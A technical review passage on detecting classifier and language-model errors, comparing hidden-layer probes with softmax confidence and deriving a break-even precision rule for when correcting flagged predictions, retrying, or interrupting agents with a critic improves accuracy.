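Arunan J records the features at five points in an image classifier and summarizes each set with 112 numbers. These numbers measure how strongly the features fluctuate at different scales and include basic statistics such as the mean and variance. A recurrent network processes the five summaries one at a time, in order, and predicts whether the classifier is wrong. The recurrent network has 1.3 million weights, about 5% as many as the classifier.

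*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models that reason about medical questions. It follows each reasoning step through the layers and finds that correct and erroneous steps differ in how much their features fluctuate in the middle and later layers. No single layer accounts for the difference. The difference also persists among steps of similar complexity, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

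*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures how much hidden states change from layer to layer and from token to token. In a model trained to reason at length, both kinds of change tend to be larger when the answer is correct, especially near the end of the text. They differ little between right and wrong answers in a model without this training.

Arunan J found slightly larger changes between layers when the image classifier was wrong, the opposite of the pattern in the reasoning model. Because the pattern varies, developers have to learn it separately for each network, and they need access to several layers to do so. Training can also be unreliable. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the AUROC of Arunan J's detector ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 96%.

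## Do hidden layers reveal more than the output probabilities?

The maximum softmax probability is available with every prediction, but reading hidden layers takes extra work. Researchers disagree about whether hidden features expose enough additional errors to justify that work.

### The two positions

Hidden layers may reveal more than the output because later layers can overwrite a correct intermediate result, which is the premise of SelfChecker. Arunan J argues similarly that signs of an error appear in the middle of a network and disappear before the output. Shin and Kim give a geometric reason to expect some information to be lost. In one network they study, the last hidden layer has 768 features, and the maximum softmax probability reduces them to one number. For any given input, small changes to the features in the 767 directions perpendicular to the number's gradient leave it almost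 the same, so it can't reflect whatever those changes reveal about errors.

Part of this loss comes from using only the top probability. The same network produces 1,000 raw scores, one per class, which could preserve everything in the 768 features. A detector that uses all the output probabilities, like Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's, avoids some of the loss without using any hidden layer.

The opposing case is that training already pushes whatever separates the classes into the output, and what remains may have nothing to do with errors. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove a version of this for a score that checks whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation. The reasoning also applies to hidden features. If, among inputs with identical raw output scores, the extra information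 has the same distribution for right and wrong predictions, then no detector that combines it with the outputs can have a higher AUROC than the best detector that uses the outputs alone.

Researchers can test this condition by comparing right and wrong predictions made with equal confidence. Kalita and Singh grouped predictions by the gap between the two highest raw scores, then measured how far the small image changes moved the raw scores within each group. On clean images, this measure added almost no information beyond the gap, separating right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

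*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives another reason for doubt. A language model itself determines whether it refuses to answer, so its hidden state must encode the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model need not represent anywhere.

In principle, the last hidden layer is at least as informative as the output, because the network computes the output from it. But an error detector has to learn from a limited number of examples, so one given thousands of features may do worse than one given a few probabilities.

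### The softmax baseline in benchmarks

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the softmax baseline at detecting errors.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on six datasets, adding corrupted images and unfamiliar kinds of input. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds and multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. ConfidNet, which reads the last hidden layer, scored 5.3 on CIFAR-10, against 5.6 for the maximum softmax probability. It was slightly worse on CIFAR-100, at 72.7 against 70.2, and much worse on photographs from wildlife cameras, at 143 against 62. Mahalanobis distance, tested on a vision transformer, did worse than the maximum softmax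 probability on the ordinary test images of all six datasets, but better on many of the tests with unknown classes.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on four classification tasks. Most of the scores that best detected ordinary errors were computed from the output probabilities, including the maximum softmax probability. When inputs came from classes very unlike the training data, scores based on feature geometry performed best with the convolutional network.

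Shin and Kim compared 20 detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using corrupted and otherwise unusual images. On a vision transformer, the maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.826 for Trust Score and 0.494 for a plain nearest-neighbor distance, which was no better than guessing.

The older finding therefore still holds for ordinary errors when feature scores are used alone. But most of the feature-based methods in these benchmarks measure distance or typicality and aren't trained on labelled errors, so the benchmarks are weaker evidence about a probe trained on a large held-out set of mistakes.

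### Using features and confidence together

A feature score that detects errors less well than the softmax probability could still improve detection when combined with it, if the score contains different information. Shin and Kim's tests show that little of its information is different. Comparing an input only with training examples of its predicted class, instead of with all training examples, raised the AUROC of their feature score by 5.6 points. When they combined the score with the softmax probability, the same change raised the AUROC by only about 0.2 points.

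Their own combined detector, CANARY, gave small but consistent gains over softmax. It matched or beat the softmax AUROC in 379 of 385 tests and was never more than 0.0002 below it. CANARY helped most where softmax was weakest. Average AUROC rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on one network but only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on another. The same pattern appeared in two versions of one network that differed only in their final training. The version with the poorer softmax ranking gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08.

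CANARY still misses an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong class. Kalita and Singh's results suggest that a second score helps most when confidence is misleading. Their score distinguished images altered to fool a classifier from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the alterations tended to raise the classifier's confidence.

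Another way to combine two scores is to give each its own threshold and accept a prediction only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose two measures for such systems. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can achieve, counting correct accepted predictions as successes. DS-AURC averages the lowest error rate available at each level of acceptance.

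Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse on the data used to choose the thresholds, because a low enough second threshold accepts everything. An improvement on that data is therefore weak evidence that the second score helps. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and inputs from similar unknown classes, adding an alternative score to softmax raised F1 from 67.42 to at most 67.67. With very different inputs, the best addition raised F1 from 57.03 to 59.16.

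Li, Sha and colleagues also chose thresholds on one mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images and tested them on another. Softmax alone scored 24.4, a measure based on hidden activations scored 24.9, and the two together scored 26.0. The combination would have scored 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images. Using both measures instead of one therefore added about one or two points, while choosing the thresholds on different data lowered the result by almost six.

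### Better ranking without better probabilities

A study of object detection gives stronger evidence for hidden features because it trains the same kind of error detector with and without them. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) tried to predict which boxes were wrong so they could choose images for further labeling. One version of their error detector used the object detector's outputs and the position and size of each box, and the other used hidden features as well.

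The experiments used 1,500 labelled images from each of two datasets, one of everyday scenes and one of driving scenes. Of each 1,500, 750 were used to train the error detectors, 375 to tune them and 375 to test them. Two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of labelling gave 16 conditions. Internal features improved the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over error types, in 15 of them. This is weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because the conditions share two sets of test images.

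The results varied greatly by type of error:

| Type of error | Conditions in which internal features helped |
|---|---|
| Box around background | 16 of 16 |
| Duplicate box | 16 of 16 |
| Badly placed box | 16 of 16 |
| Wrong class and badly placed box | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong class only | 2 of 16 |

An ordinary classifier can make only one of these errors, predicting the wrong class, and internal features rarely helped detect it. This is probably because the class probabilities already indicate when the class is doubtful, while nothing in the output directly indicates that a box is misplaced or duplicated. The 15 out of 16 result is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden layers would help detect a classifier's errors.

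Internal features also improved the Brier score in only 4 of the 16 conditions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, so lower is better. Unlike measures such as AUROC, it depends on the values of the scores and not only on their order.

Suppose 10 of 100 predictions are wrong. One detector gives every prediction an error probability of 0.10. It can't rank them, so its AUROC is 0.5, but its Brier score is 0.09. A second detector gives the wrong predictions an error probability of 0.95 and the correct ones 0.60. It ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its Brier score is 0.32, more than three times as bad.

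This matters when someone picks a threshold. If the second detector flags every prediction with an error probability above 0.5, it flags all 100, and its precision is 10%. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 would give a precision of 100%. Developers can benefit from a good ranking, but they have to find the threshold on labelled examples instead of treating the scores as accurate probabilities.

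Platt scaling uses labelled examples to correct confidence scores. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a probability, normally without changing the order. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with several output-based confidence signals before and after this step. Before scaling, the probes had the best Brier score and the smallest calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. After scaling, the output-based signals generally had smaller calibration errors than the probes, although a linear probe kept the best Brier score. This simple correction could therefore give the output-based signals part of the probes' initial advantage.

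### A large advantage over a weak baseline

Arunan J reports a much larger advantage for hidden features than the benchmarks show. A detector that follows features from layer to layer in a CIFAR-10 classifier averaged an AUROC of 79.0% over three random seeds, compared with 50.5% for the maximum softmax probability.

The three runs behind this average varied widely, at 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. With so few runs and so much spread, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean extends from about 16% to beyond 100%, so the true mean could easily be no better than the baseline. Arunan J then used the 90.9% run to test which components mattered. A developer who trained this detector once might get one that works well or not at all, though testing it on labelled data would show which.

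The proposed explanation is also weakly supported. The changes in frequency patterns between layers, which Arunan J calls "spectral drift", are on average only 0.16 standard deviations larger in wrong predictions than in correct ones. The difference is statistically significant because the test used 10,000 predictions, but the two groups overlap almost completely. If both followed a bell curve, drift alone would have an AUROC of about 54.5%. Removing the part of the detector that measures these frequencies raised the AUROC of one run from 90.9% to 95.8%, so the successful runs probably learned mainly something other than drift.

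The baselines are the most serious problem. An AUROC of 50.5% would mean that the classifier was just as confident when wrong as when right. Other studies of CIFAR-10 report nothing like this:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC of maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arunan J, ResNet-50 | 94% | 50.5% |
| Jaeger and colleagues, convolutional network | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Jaeger and colleagues, vision transformer | 98.8% | 94.9% |
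| Kalita and Singh, four networks with only the last layer trained on CIFAR-10 | 84–88% | 88.3% |

Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 and got an average of 92.0%. Arunan J attributes the low baselines to the difficulty of the task, since right and wrong predictions come from the same kind of image, but that was equally true in the other studies.

Rounding can lower a softmax baseline's AUROC. When raw scores are high, a computer may round many top probabilities to exactly 1, which loses their order. Jaeger and colleagues found this in 82% of their vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. It lowered the AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%, and to 69.3% at 16-bit precision. But their convolutional network still reached 92.0% at 16 bits, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the softmax baseline's 50.5%. An error in the evaluation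 seems more likely, especially since Mahalanobis distance scored 32.7%, far below chance.

Compared with a softmax baseline of 92% to 94%, the detector would do worse on average and two to four points better in its best run. These figures come from different networks, so they don't show how the detector would compare with a sound baseline on its own classifier. But they remove most of the reason to believe it has an advantage of 25 to 30 points.

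### Probes and confidence in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and researchers can average these into a confidence score for the whole answer. Several studies compare such scores with hidden-layer probes on the same answers.

| Task and model | AUROC, confidence or surface features | AUROC, hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Ouro-RLTT | 0.731 | 0.745 |
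| Logic, first 48 tokens, Ouro-RLTT | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Code, DiffuCoder-7B | 0.838 | 0.842 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.703 | 0.677 |

The two code results come from *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), which compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same programming problem so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing hard problems. The probe detected errors slightly better than confidence did on one model and slightly worse on the other, even though the paper chose the best layer using the same scores it reported, which favors the probe. However, the DiffuCoder comparison covered only 19 problems.

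The other two results come from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. In the mathematics test, adding hidden states to the surface features (text length and token confidence) raised the AUROC by 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112), to 0.797. Two flaws in the test weaken the evidence that hidden states add information. The text given to the probe stopped at the first appearance of the correct answer, so its length depended on the label. Many answers also counted as wrong only because the model had run out of room to finish.

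The logic test avoided the first flaw by using only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Hidden states did far better than token confidence on this test. But on 1,164 further questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as hidden states. Adding hidden states to that combination gained about 0.05, which was too small to distinguish from chance in this test.

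Question difficulty did not fully explain the probe's performance. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. But a separate language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the signal. Developers could therefore get most of the benefit in this case without access to the hidden layers.

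*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares hidden states with features of the prompt rather than with output confidence. Hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 points better than the strongest baseline across all questions, but 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences were within the variation between test splits.

### A fair comparison

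Many of these disagreements come from comparing a trained detector that uses hidden layers with an untrained confidence score. The two differ in both the information they use and whether they were trained. To isolate the value of hidden layers, developers can train the same kind of detector separately on outputs, on hidden features, and on both together.

1. Give the outputs-only version the full list of probabilities or raw scores, computed at 64-bit precision. Give all three versions any other cheap information, such as prompt length.
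2. Use the same training, tuning and test examples for every version, and keep related items together. Choose layers and settings without looking at the test examples, and spend equal effort on tuning each version.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report every result as well as the average.
4. For each version, find the threshold that gives the recall needed, using examples outside the test set. Then compare precision on the test set, and check that the recall there is close to the target.

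The hidden-only version helps to interpret the other two. If it includes the last hidden layer, its input determines the output, so with enough examples it should at least match the outputs-only version. If it does worse, the detector probably has too few examples or is the wrong kind of model. In that case, seeing no gain from combining the inputs is only weak evidence that the hidden layers lack useful information.

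AUROC can't replace the last step, because the size of a change in AUROC can be a poor guide to how much it matters at the recall an operator uses. In the earlier example of 10,000 predictions with 1,000 errors, the detector has a recall of 60% and makes 180 false flags. If adding hidden features cuts the false flags to 120, precision rises from 77% to 83%. Yet if the false-positive rate falls by the same two-thirds of a percentage point at every level of recall, AUROC rises by only 0.007. Conversely, an AUROC gain of 0.05 could come entirely from recall levels above 90% and not help an operator working at 60%.

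The test set also has to be large enough to show a difference of this size. With only 1,000 predictions and 100 errors, the same detector would make about 60 true flags and 18 false ones. Chance would typically change the number of false flags by about four, which would put precision between 73% and 81%. Testing every version on the same examples removes some of this noise, since an unusually hard test set affects them all.

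## How precise a flag must be before correction helps

Correcting flagged predictions makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Whether accuracy rises overall depends on the precision of the flags and on the correction's repair and damage rates. The repair rate, R, is the share of flagged wrong predictions that the correction makes right. The damage rate, D, is the share of flagged correct predictions that it makes wrong.

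### The break-even rule

Suppose a detector raises N flags with precision p. Then pN of the flagged predictions are wrong, and the correction repairs pNR of them. The other (1 − p)N are correct, and it spoils (1 − p)ND of those. Unflagged predictions stay as they are, so the net gain in correct predictions is

N[pR − (1 − p)D]

This is positive only when pR is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

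p > D/(R + D)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. Equivalently, the ratio of true to false flags must exceed D/R. If a correction spoils correct predictions at twice the rate it repairs wrong ones, it needs more than two true flags for every false one.

The formula gives an exact count on labelled examples, where R and D come from the flagged predictions themselves. It only approximates what a different detector would achieve, because that detector may flag errors that are easier or harder to repair. The formula also weights all errors equally, an assumption that the section on thresholds drops.

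*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) reaches the same rule for language models that answer financial questions. These answers can be partly wrong, so the rule uses the share of required facts that a draft gets wrong or leaves out instead of precision. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to corrections that also affect unflagged cases. For example, an engineer might respond to some failures by rewriting the program that produces all the answers. The change in accuracy can then differ from the formula's prediction by at most the share of answers that change without being flagged.

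### What recall contributes

If the classifier makes E errors, the detector raises E × recall true flags, and the net gain can also be written as

E × recall × [R − D(1 − p)/p]

Recall can't be negative, so the sign depends on the part in brackets, which contains precision but not recall. Recall determines the size of the gain or loss. Doubling recall at the same precision doubles the gain if precision is above break-even, or the loss if it is below.

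Developers usually raise recall by lowering the threshold, which tends to lower precision as well. The extra flags must exceed the break-even precision on their own. Otherwise they reduce the gain, even if overall precision stays above break-even.

### Flipping and replacing labels

The simplest correction is to flip the label of a two-class classifier. If "fraudulent" is wrong, "genuine" must be right, so R and D are both 1 and the break-even precision is 50%.

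With more than two classes, the correction must choose among several other labels. Replacing a correct label always makes it wrong, so D is still 1, but R may be much lower. If the replacement is right for half of the true flags, the break-even precision is 1/1.5, or 67%. Choosing at random among the other nine classes in a ten-class problem would give an R of 1/9 and a break-even precision of 90%.

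The table shows the result of acting on every flag in the earlier example of 10,000 predictions, where precision was 77% with 1,000 errors and 23% with 100 errors. The last row assumes a hypothetical correction that fixes half of the flagged errors and spoils one in ten of the flagged correct answers.

| Correction | R | D | Break-even precision | Net gain, 1,000 wrong | Net gain, 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
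| Flip a two-class label | 100% | 100% | 50% | +420 | −138 |
| Pick another class, right half the time | 50% | 100% | 67% | +120 | −168 |
| Correction that rarely spoils | 50% | 10% | 17% | +282 | +10 |

With the better classifier, flipping labels lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 97.6%. No other way of replacing labels would help either, because when D is 1, the break-even precision can't fall below 50%, even if every replacement for a wrong label is right. For correction to help, the detector would need higher precision, or the correction would have to leave most correct answers intact.

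The rule also gives the minimum classifier error rate at which a given detector is useful. With this detector, the odds that a flagged prediction is wrong are 30 times the odds for predictions overall, so flipping flagged labels helps only if the classifier errs on more than 3.2% of its predictions. Using the replacement that is right half the time helps only if the error rate is above 6.25%.

The rule also explains why SelfChecker's alternative labels helped ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-100. Given the labels' repair rates, the break-even precision was 79% on Fashion-MNIST, where the detector reached 81%, and 85% on CIFAR-100, where it reached 83%.

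### A detector barely above break-even

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured R and D for a correction that asks a language model to try again. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, correctly answered 367 of 1,319 school mathematics questions (27.8%). The detector examined the model's written working instead of its hidden layers. It checked, for instance, whether the equations were true and whether the working used the numbers in the question. Its AUROC was 0.741.

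The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, and the system replaced each flagged answer with a second attempt.

| | Flagged | Changed by the second attempt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 473 | 58 repaired | R = 12.3% |
| Correct answers | 67 | 50 spoiled | D = 74.6% |

Break-even was therefore 85.9%. The detector's precision of 87.6% was just above it, and the system gained eight correct answers. Chance could easily produce a gain of this size (p = 0.50). Sampling error in R alone could put break-even anywhere from about 83% to 89%, so the results don't establish that the detector's precision was above break-even. Hegde's most successful policy used additional evidence to choose between the first and second answers. It gained 15 correct answers, which was not statistically significant either.

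A detector that used the same 540 retries only on wrong answers would gain about 66 correct answers, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would gain the same number. A perfect detector with no limit on retries would flag all 952 wrong answers and gain about 117. These estimates assume that retries would fix newly flagged errors as often as they fix the ones already flagged.

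The repair rate was low partly because two thirds of the wrong answers contained no false equations. Their mistakes were elsewhere, often in the choice of method or in a misreading of the question. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of wrong answers began with correct steps that a repair could keep. For the rest, the model would have to start over on a question it had just answered incorrectly.

The damage rate was high because the model was unreliable. When it retried a flagged question it had answered correctly, it was right again only 25% of the time. LLaMA-2-7B-chat is a small model from 2023 and very weak by current standards. A stronger model would probably repeat its correct answers more often, which would lower D. Hegde notes that the rule applies to other models, though these rates may not.

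Hegde also used 1,500 training questions to estimate the gain at different thresholds. On these questions R was 16.1% and D was 76.5%, so the break-even precision was 82.6%. The last column, calculated from Hegde's figures, gives the precision of only the flags added since the previous row.

| Answers flagged | Precision of all flags | Expected net gain | Precision of added flags |
|---|---|---|---|
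| 10% | 97.3% | +20.4 | 97% |
| 20% | 95.7% | +36.3 | 94% |
| 40% | 90.7% | +44.7 | 86% |
| 50% | 88.0% | +37.4 | 77% |
| 70% | 82.1% | −5.0 | 67% |
| 100% | 71.2% | −158.5 | 46% |

Of the thresholds shown, flagging 40% of answers gives the largest gain. Going from 40% to 50% reduces the gain because only 77% of the added flags are correct, although the precision of all the flags together is still well above break-even. Retrying every answer, as you would with no detector (last row), would lose about 158 correct answers out of 1,500, even though 71% of the answers were wrong to begin with.

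The repair rate fell from 16.1% on the training questions to 12.3% on the test questions, which raised break-even by more than three points. The retry used a diagnosis of the error, which was almost always right on the training questions. On the test questions, the diagnosis came from a classifier that was right only 59% of the time. A developer who measures the repair rate under better conditions than the system will face in use can therefore set the threshold too low.

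### A critic that interrupts an agent

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections made during a task. The agents are language models that work in steps, for example by searching for a fact and then answering. After each step, a second, smaller language model, the critic, estimates the probability that the task will fail. If that probability is high enough, the system either undoes the step and lets the agent try again, or adds a warning that the step may lead to failure.

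The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on samples from 21 tasks that it had not seen in training. Vasudev and colleagues then ran three agents with and without it on HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (assistant tasks that require tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They tried four versions of the intervention, and the table gives the average success rates for the best and worst.

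| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
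| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even the best version cut MiniMax-M2.1's success on HotPotQA by about 26 points. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time without it. The largest gain there was only 2.8 points, and picking the best of four versions exaggerates the gains. Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8 points as evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size.

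They explain the pattern with a condition on the failure rate f, the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. Intervention helps when

f > d/(r + d)

Here r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful tasks that it disrupts. The paper proposes estimating both rates in a 50-task pilot before deployment.

The condition looks different from the break-even rule because it doesn't mention precision, but the two are the same inequality. R and D cover only flagged cases, whereas r and d cover all of them. A failing task is rescued only if the critic flags it and the intervention then works. If the intervention changes nothing without a flag, then

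r = recall × R and d = false-positive rate × D

Putting these into the condition gives

f × recall × R > (1 − f) × false-positive rate × D

On the left, f × recall is the share of tasks that are failing and flagged, and on the right, (1 − f) × false-positive rate is the share that would succeed but are flagged. Dividing both sides by the share of tasks that are flagged gives the break-even rule, pR > (1 − p)D.

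In the running example, for the replacement that is right half the time, r is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and d is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The condition then requires a failure rate above 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%, the same figure as before.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to interruption. This doesn't follow from their condition, because a more accurate critic would raise r or lower d. Their results also suggest that the flags were much less precise than an AUROC of 0.94 might imply. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen-3-8B, the critic intervened at least three times in each of 78 tasks, yet the agent had failed only 42 of the 100 without it. The agent could therefore solve at least 36 of those 78 tasks alone, so the critic's precision, counted by task, was at most 54%.

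In a separate test on the same questions, the critic did little better than random interventions at a matching rate. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 51% to 54% of the time with the critic, depending on the threshold, and 49% with random interventions. For MiniMax-M2.1, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in tasks that would otherwise fail would raise success from 64% to 68%. That gain is modest, but 68% is almost 30 points higher than the success rate with the real critic.

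The agent's response matters too. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 responded very differently to the same critic on the same questions. MiniMax-M2.1 often got stuck in repeated interventions and ran out of steps, and the share of tasks it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

### Damage or ordinary variation?

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next without any intervention, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Vasudev and colleagues calculate r and d by comparing a run without the critic to a separate run with it. Some of the tasks they count as disrupted or rescued might therefore have changed outcome in a second run even without the critic.

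Nie and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that returns either of two outcomes with equal probability. Two independent runs differ half the time, even though the program has not improved or worsened.

Ordinary variation adds as many apparent rescues as apparent disruptions on average, so it doesn't bias the overall change in success. But it inflates both r and d, so a d of 20% is not evidence that an intervention harms a fifth of successful tasks. The variation also moves the calculated break-even towards the agent's current failure rate, f. If the critic did nothing, d/(r + d) would equal f on average.

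Vasudev and colleagues don't describe a comparison of two runs without the critic, but another of their results gives a rough idea of how much such runs vary. They calculate that choosing the better of two runs for each question would raise Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If neither run used the critic, about 11 questions in 100 succeeded only in the second run, and about 11 only in the first. In the run described above, the critic appeared to disrupt 11 tasks and rescue 7, but ordinary variation could account for all 11 disruptions.

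Some disruptions were still real. In one case, the agent immediately gave the correct English term for a piece of Cantonese slang, but after three interventions it answered in Chinese characters. Variation also can't explain MiniMax-M2.1's drop on HotPotQA. Its three runs without the critic succeeded 61% to 69% of the time, while its runs with the critic never exceeded 42%.

Hegde's damage rate doesn't have this problem. The system already had a correct answer and replaced it with a worse one, so the damage was real even if the second attempt failed by chance. A developer needs whichever study's measure matches the system. Ordinary variation counts as damage if the system discards an original answer, but if it interrupts an unfinished attempt, the developer has to compare it with a repeated attempt that was not interrupted.

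### Break-even precision in four language models

Theron (2026) made such a comparison in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four small language models solved mathematics problems and rated their confidence after each step. Theron cut solutions off at the first wrong step, replaced the model's rating with either 10% or 95%, and had the model continue from that point eight times. Theron also ran the test on correct solutions to measure the harm from false flags.

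The repair rate is the difference in success between the 10% and 95% ratings after a wrong step. The damage rate is the corresponding drop in success after a correct step. Ordinary variation affects both groups of continuations, so it cancels out on average. Theron tested the models with standard instructions and with instructions to re-examine earlier steps whenever the rating was below 50%.

| Model | R, standard | D, standard | Break-even | R, re-examine | D, re-examine | Break-even |
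|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 3.5% | 35.8% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2% | 13.0% | 56.0% | 15.9% | 22.8% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 7.6% | 67.3% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5% | 18.1% | 44.6% | 35.0% | 9.1% | 20.5% |

A detector with a precision of 50% would therefore improve Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 but harm Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The instruction to re-examine also affected the models differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the repair rate but raised the damage rate more, so the model needed slightly more precise flags than it did without the instruction.

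The lowest figure, 20.5% for Phi-4, is uncertain because it comes from only 25 wrong and 18 correct partial solutions, and the damage rate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Break-even also depends on the baseline. When the detector raised no flag, a deployed system would probably keep the model's own rating instead of changing it to 95%. After a wrong step, Llama-3.1-8B recovered 13.4% of the time with its own ratings and 10.6% with a rating of 95%, so using its own ratings as the baseline lowers R from 10.2% to 7.4%. If D stayed the same, break-even would rise from 56% to about 64%. Theron didn't test the models' own ratings on correct steps, so the true figure is unknown.

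All these figures assume that the detector flags a solution exactly at its first wrong step. A detector that checks every step can raise a false flag earlier. With a false-positive rate of 5% per step, a solution that goes wrong at its sixth step has a 23% chance of at least one false flag before then.

### When repair almost always works

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) studies a correction with a very high repair rate. The system extracts facts such as molecular formulas from a language model's answer and looks them up in scientific databases. If a value doesn't match, the system gives the model the database value and asks it to answer again. The database works almost like an oracle, but only for facts that it contains and that the system can extract.

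They express the error rate after correction as

e₁ = e₀(1 − recall × R) + (1 − e₀) × false-positive rate × D

where e₀ is the error rate before it. The first part counts errors that remain because the detector missed them or the repair failed. The second part counts new errors from false flags. The fall in the error rate, e₀ − e₁, is the net gain from the break-even formula divided by the total number of answers.

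For molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, recall was 82% and R was 97%. If false flags do negligible harm, the equation predicts an error rate of 4.5% after correction. The observed rate was about 4%.

Polat and colleagues' full system fixed 86 answers and spoiled 6, even though only 51% of the detector's flags on formulas were correct when they ran it on stored answers. If its flags were equally precise in use, the detector raised about 89 true and 85 false flags. D would then be about 7%, and the break-even precision would also be near 7%. A model that has already given the right formula usually keeps it when the database value agrees.

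Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck, while Hegde concludes that repair is. Both can be right, because the share of errors repaired is recall multiplied by the repair rate, R. In the chemistry system, R was between 80% and 97% for every kind of fact, but recall ranged from 19% to 94%, so missed errors were the main limit. Hegde's repair rate was only 12.3%, so even perfect detection could not have led to many more repairs.

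Raising recall with uninformative flags also did not help the chemistry system. For formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is, the database check caught only 19% of errors. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged an answer when repeated samples from the model disagreed. Recall rose to about 95% where the system could extract a value, but the error rate did not fall. With one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the second detector flagged 94% of the correct answers and had a precision of 28%. This detector also supplied no database value, so the model had to generate a new answer without one, and only 46% of the new answers were correct.

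## Choosing what happens to a flagged prediction

A system can withhold a flagged answer, refer it to a person, replace it with another label, have the model try again, or alter the model's hidden features while it computes the answer. These actions have very different repair rates (R) and damage rates (D), so flags that are precise enough for one can be too imprecise for another.

| Action | R | D | Main cost |
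|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | 0% | 100% | Users get no answer |
| Refer it to a person | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Reviewers' time |
| Replace the label | 100% with two classes, often far lower with more | 100% | Almost none |
| Ask the model again | Usually below 50% | About 1% to 75% | Another run of the model |
| Alter hidden features | 0% to 67% | 0% to 100% | Access to the network, and tuning for each one |

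The figures in the last two rows come from studies in this section and the previous one. Some cover all answers, not only flagged ones. The figures exclude retries that receive new facts, such as those in Polat and colleagues' chemistry system, where R reached 97%.

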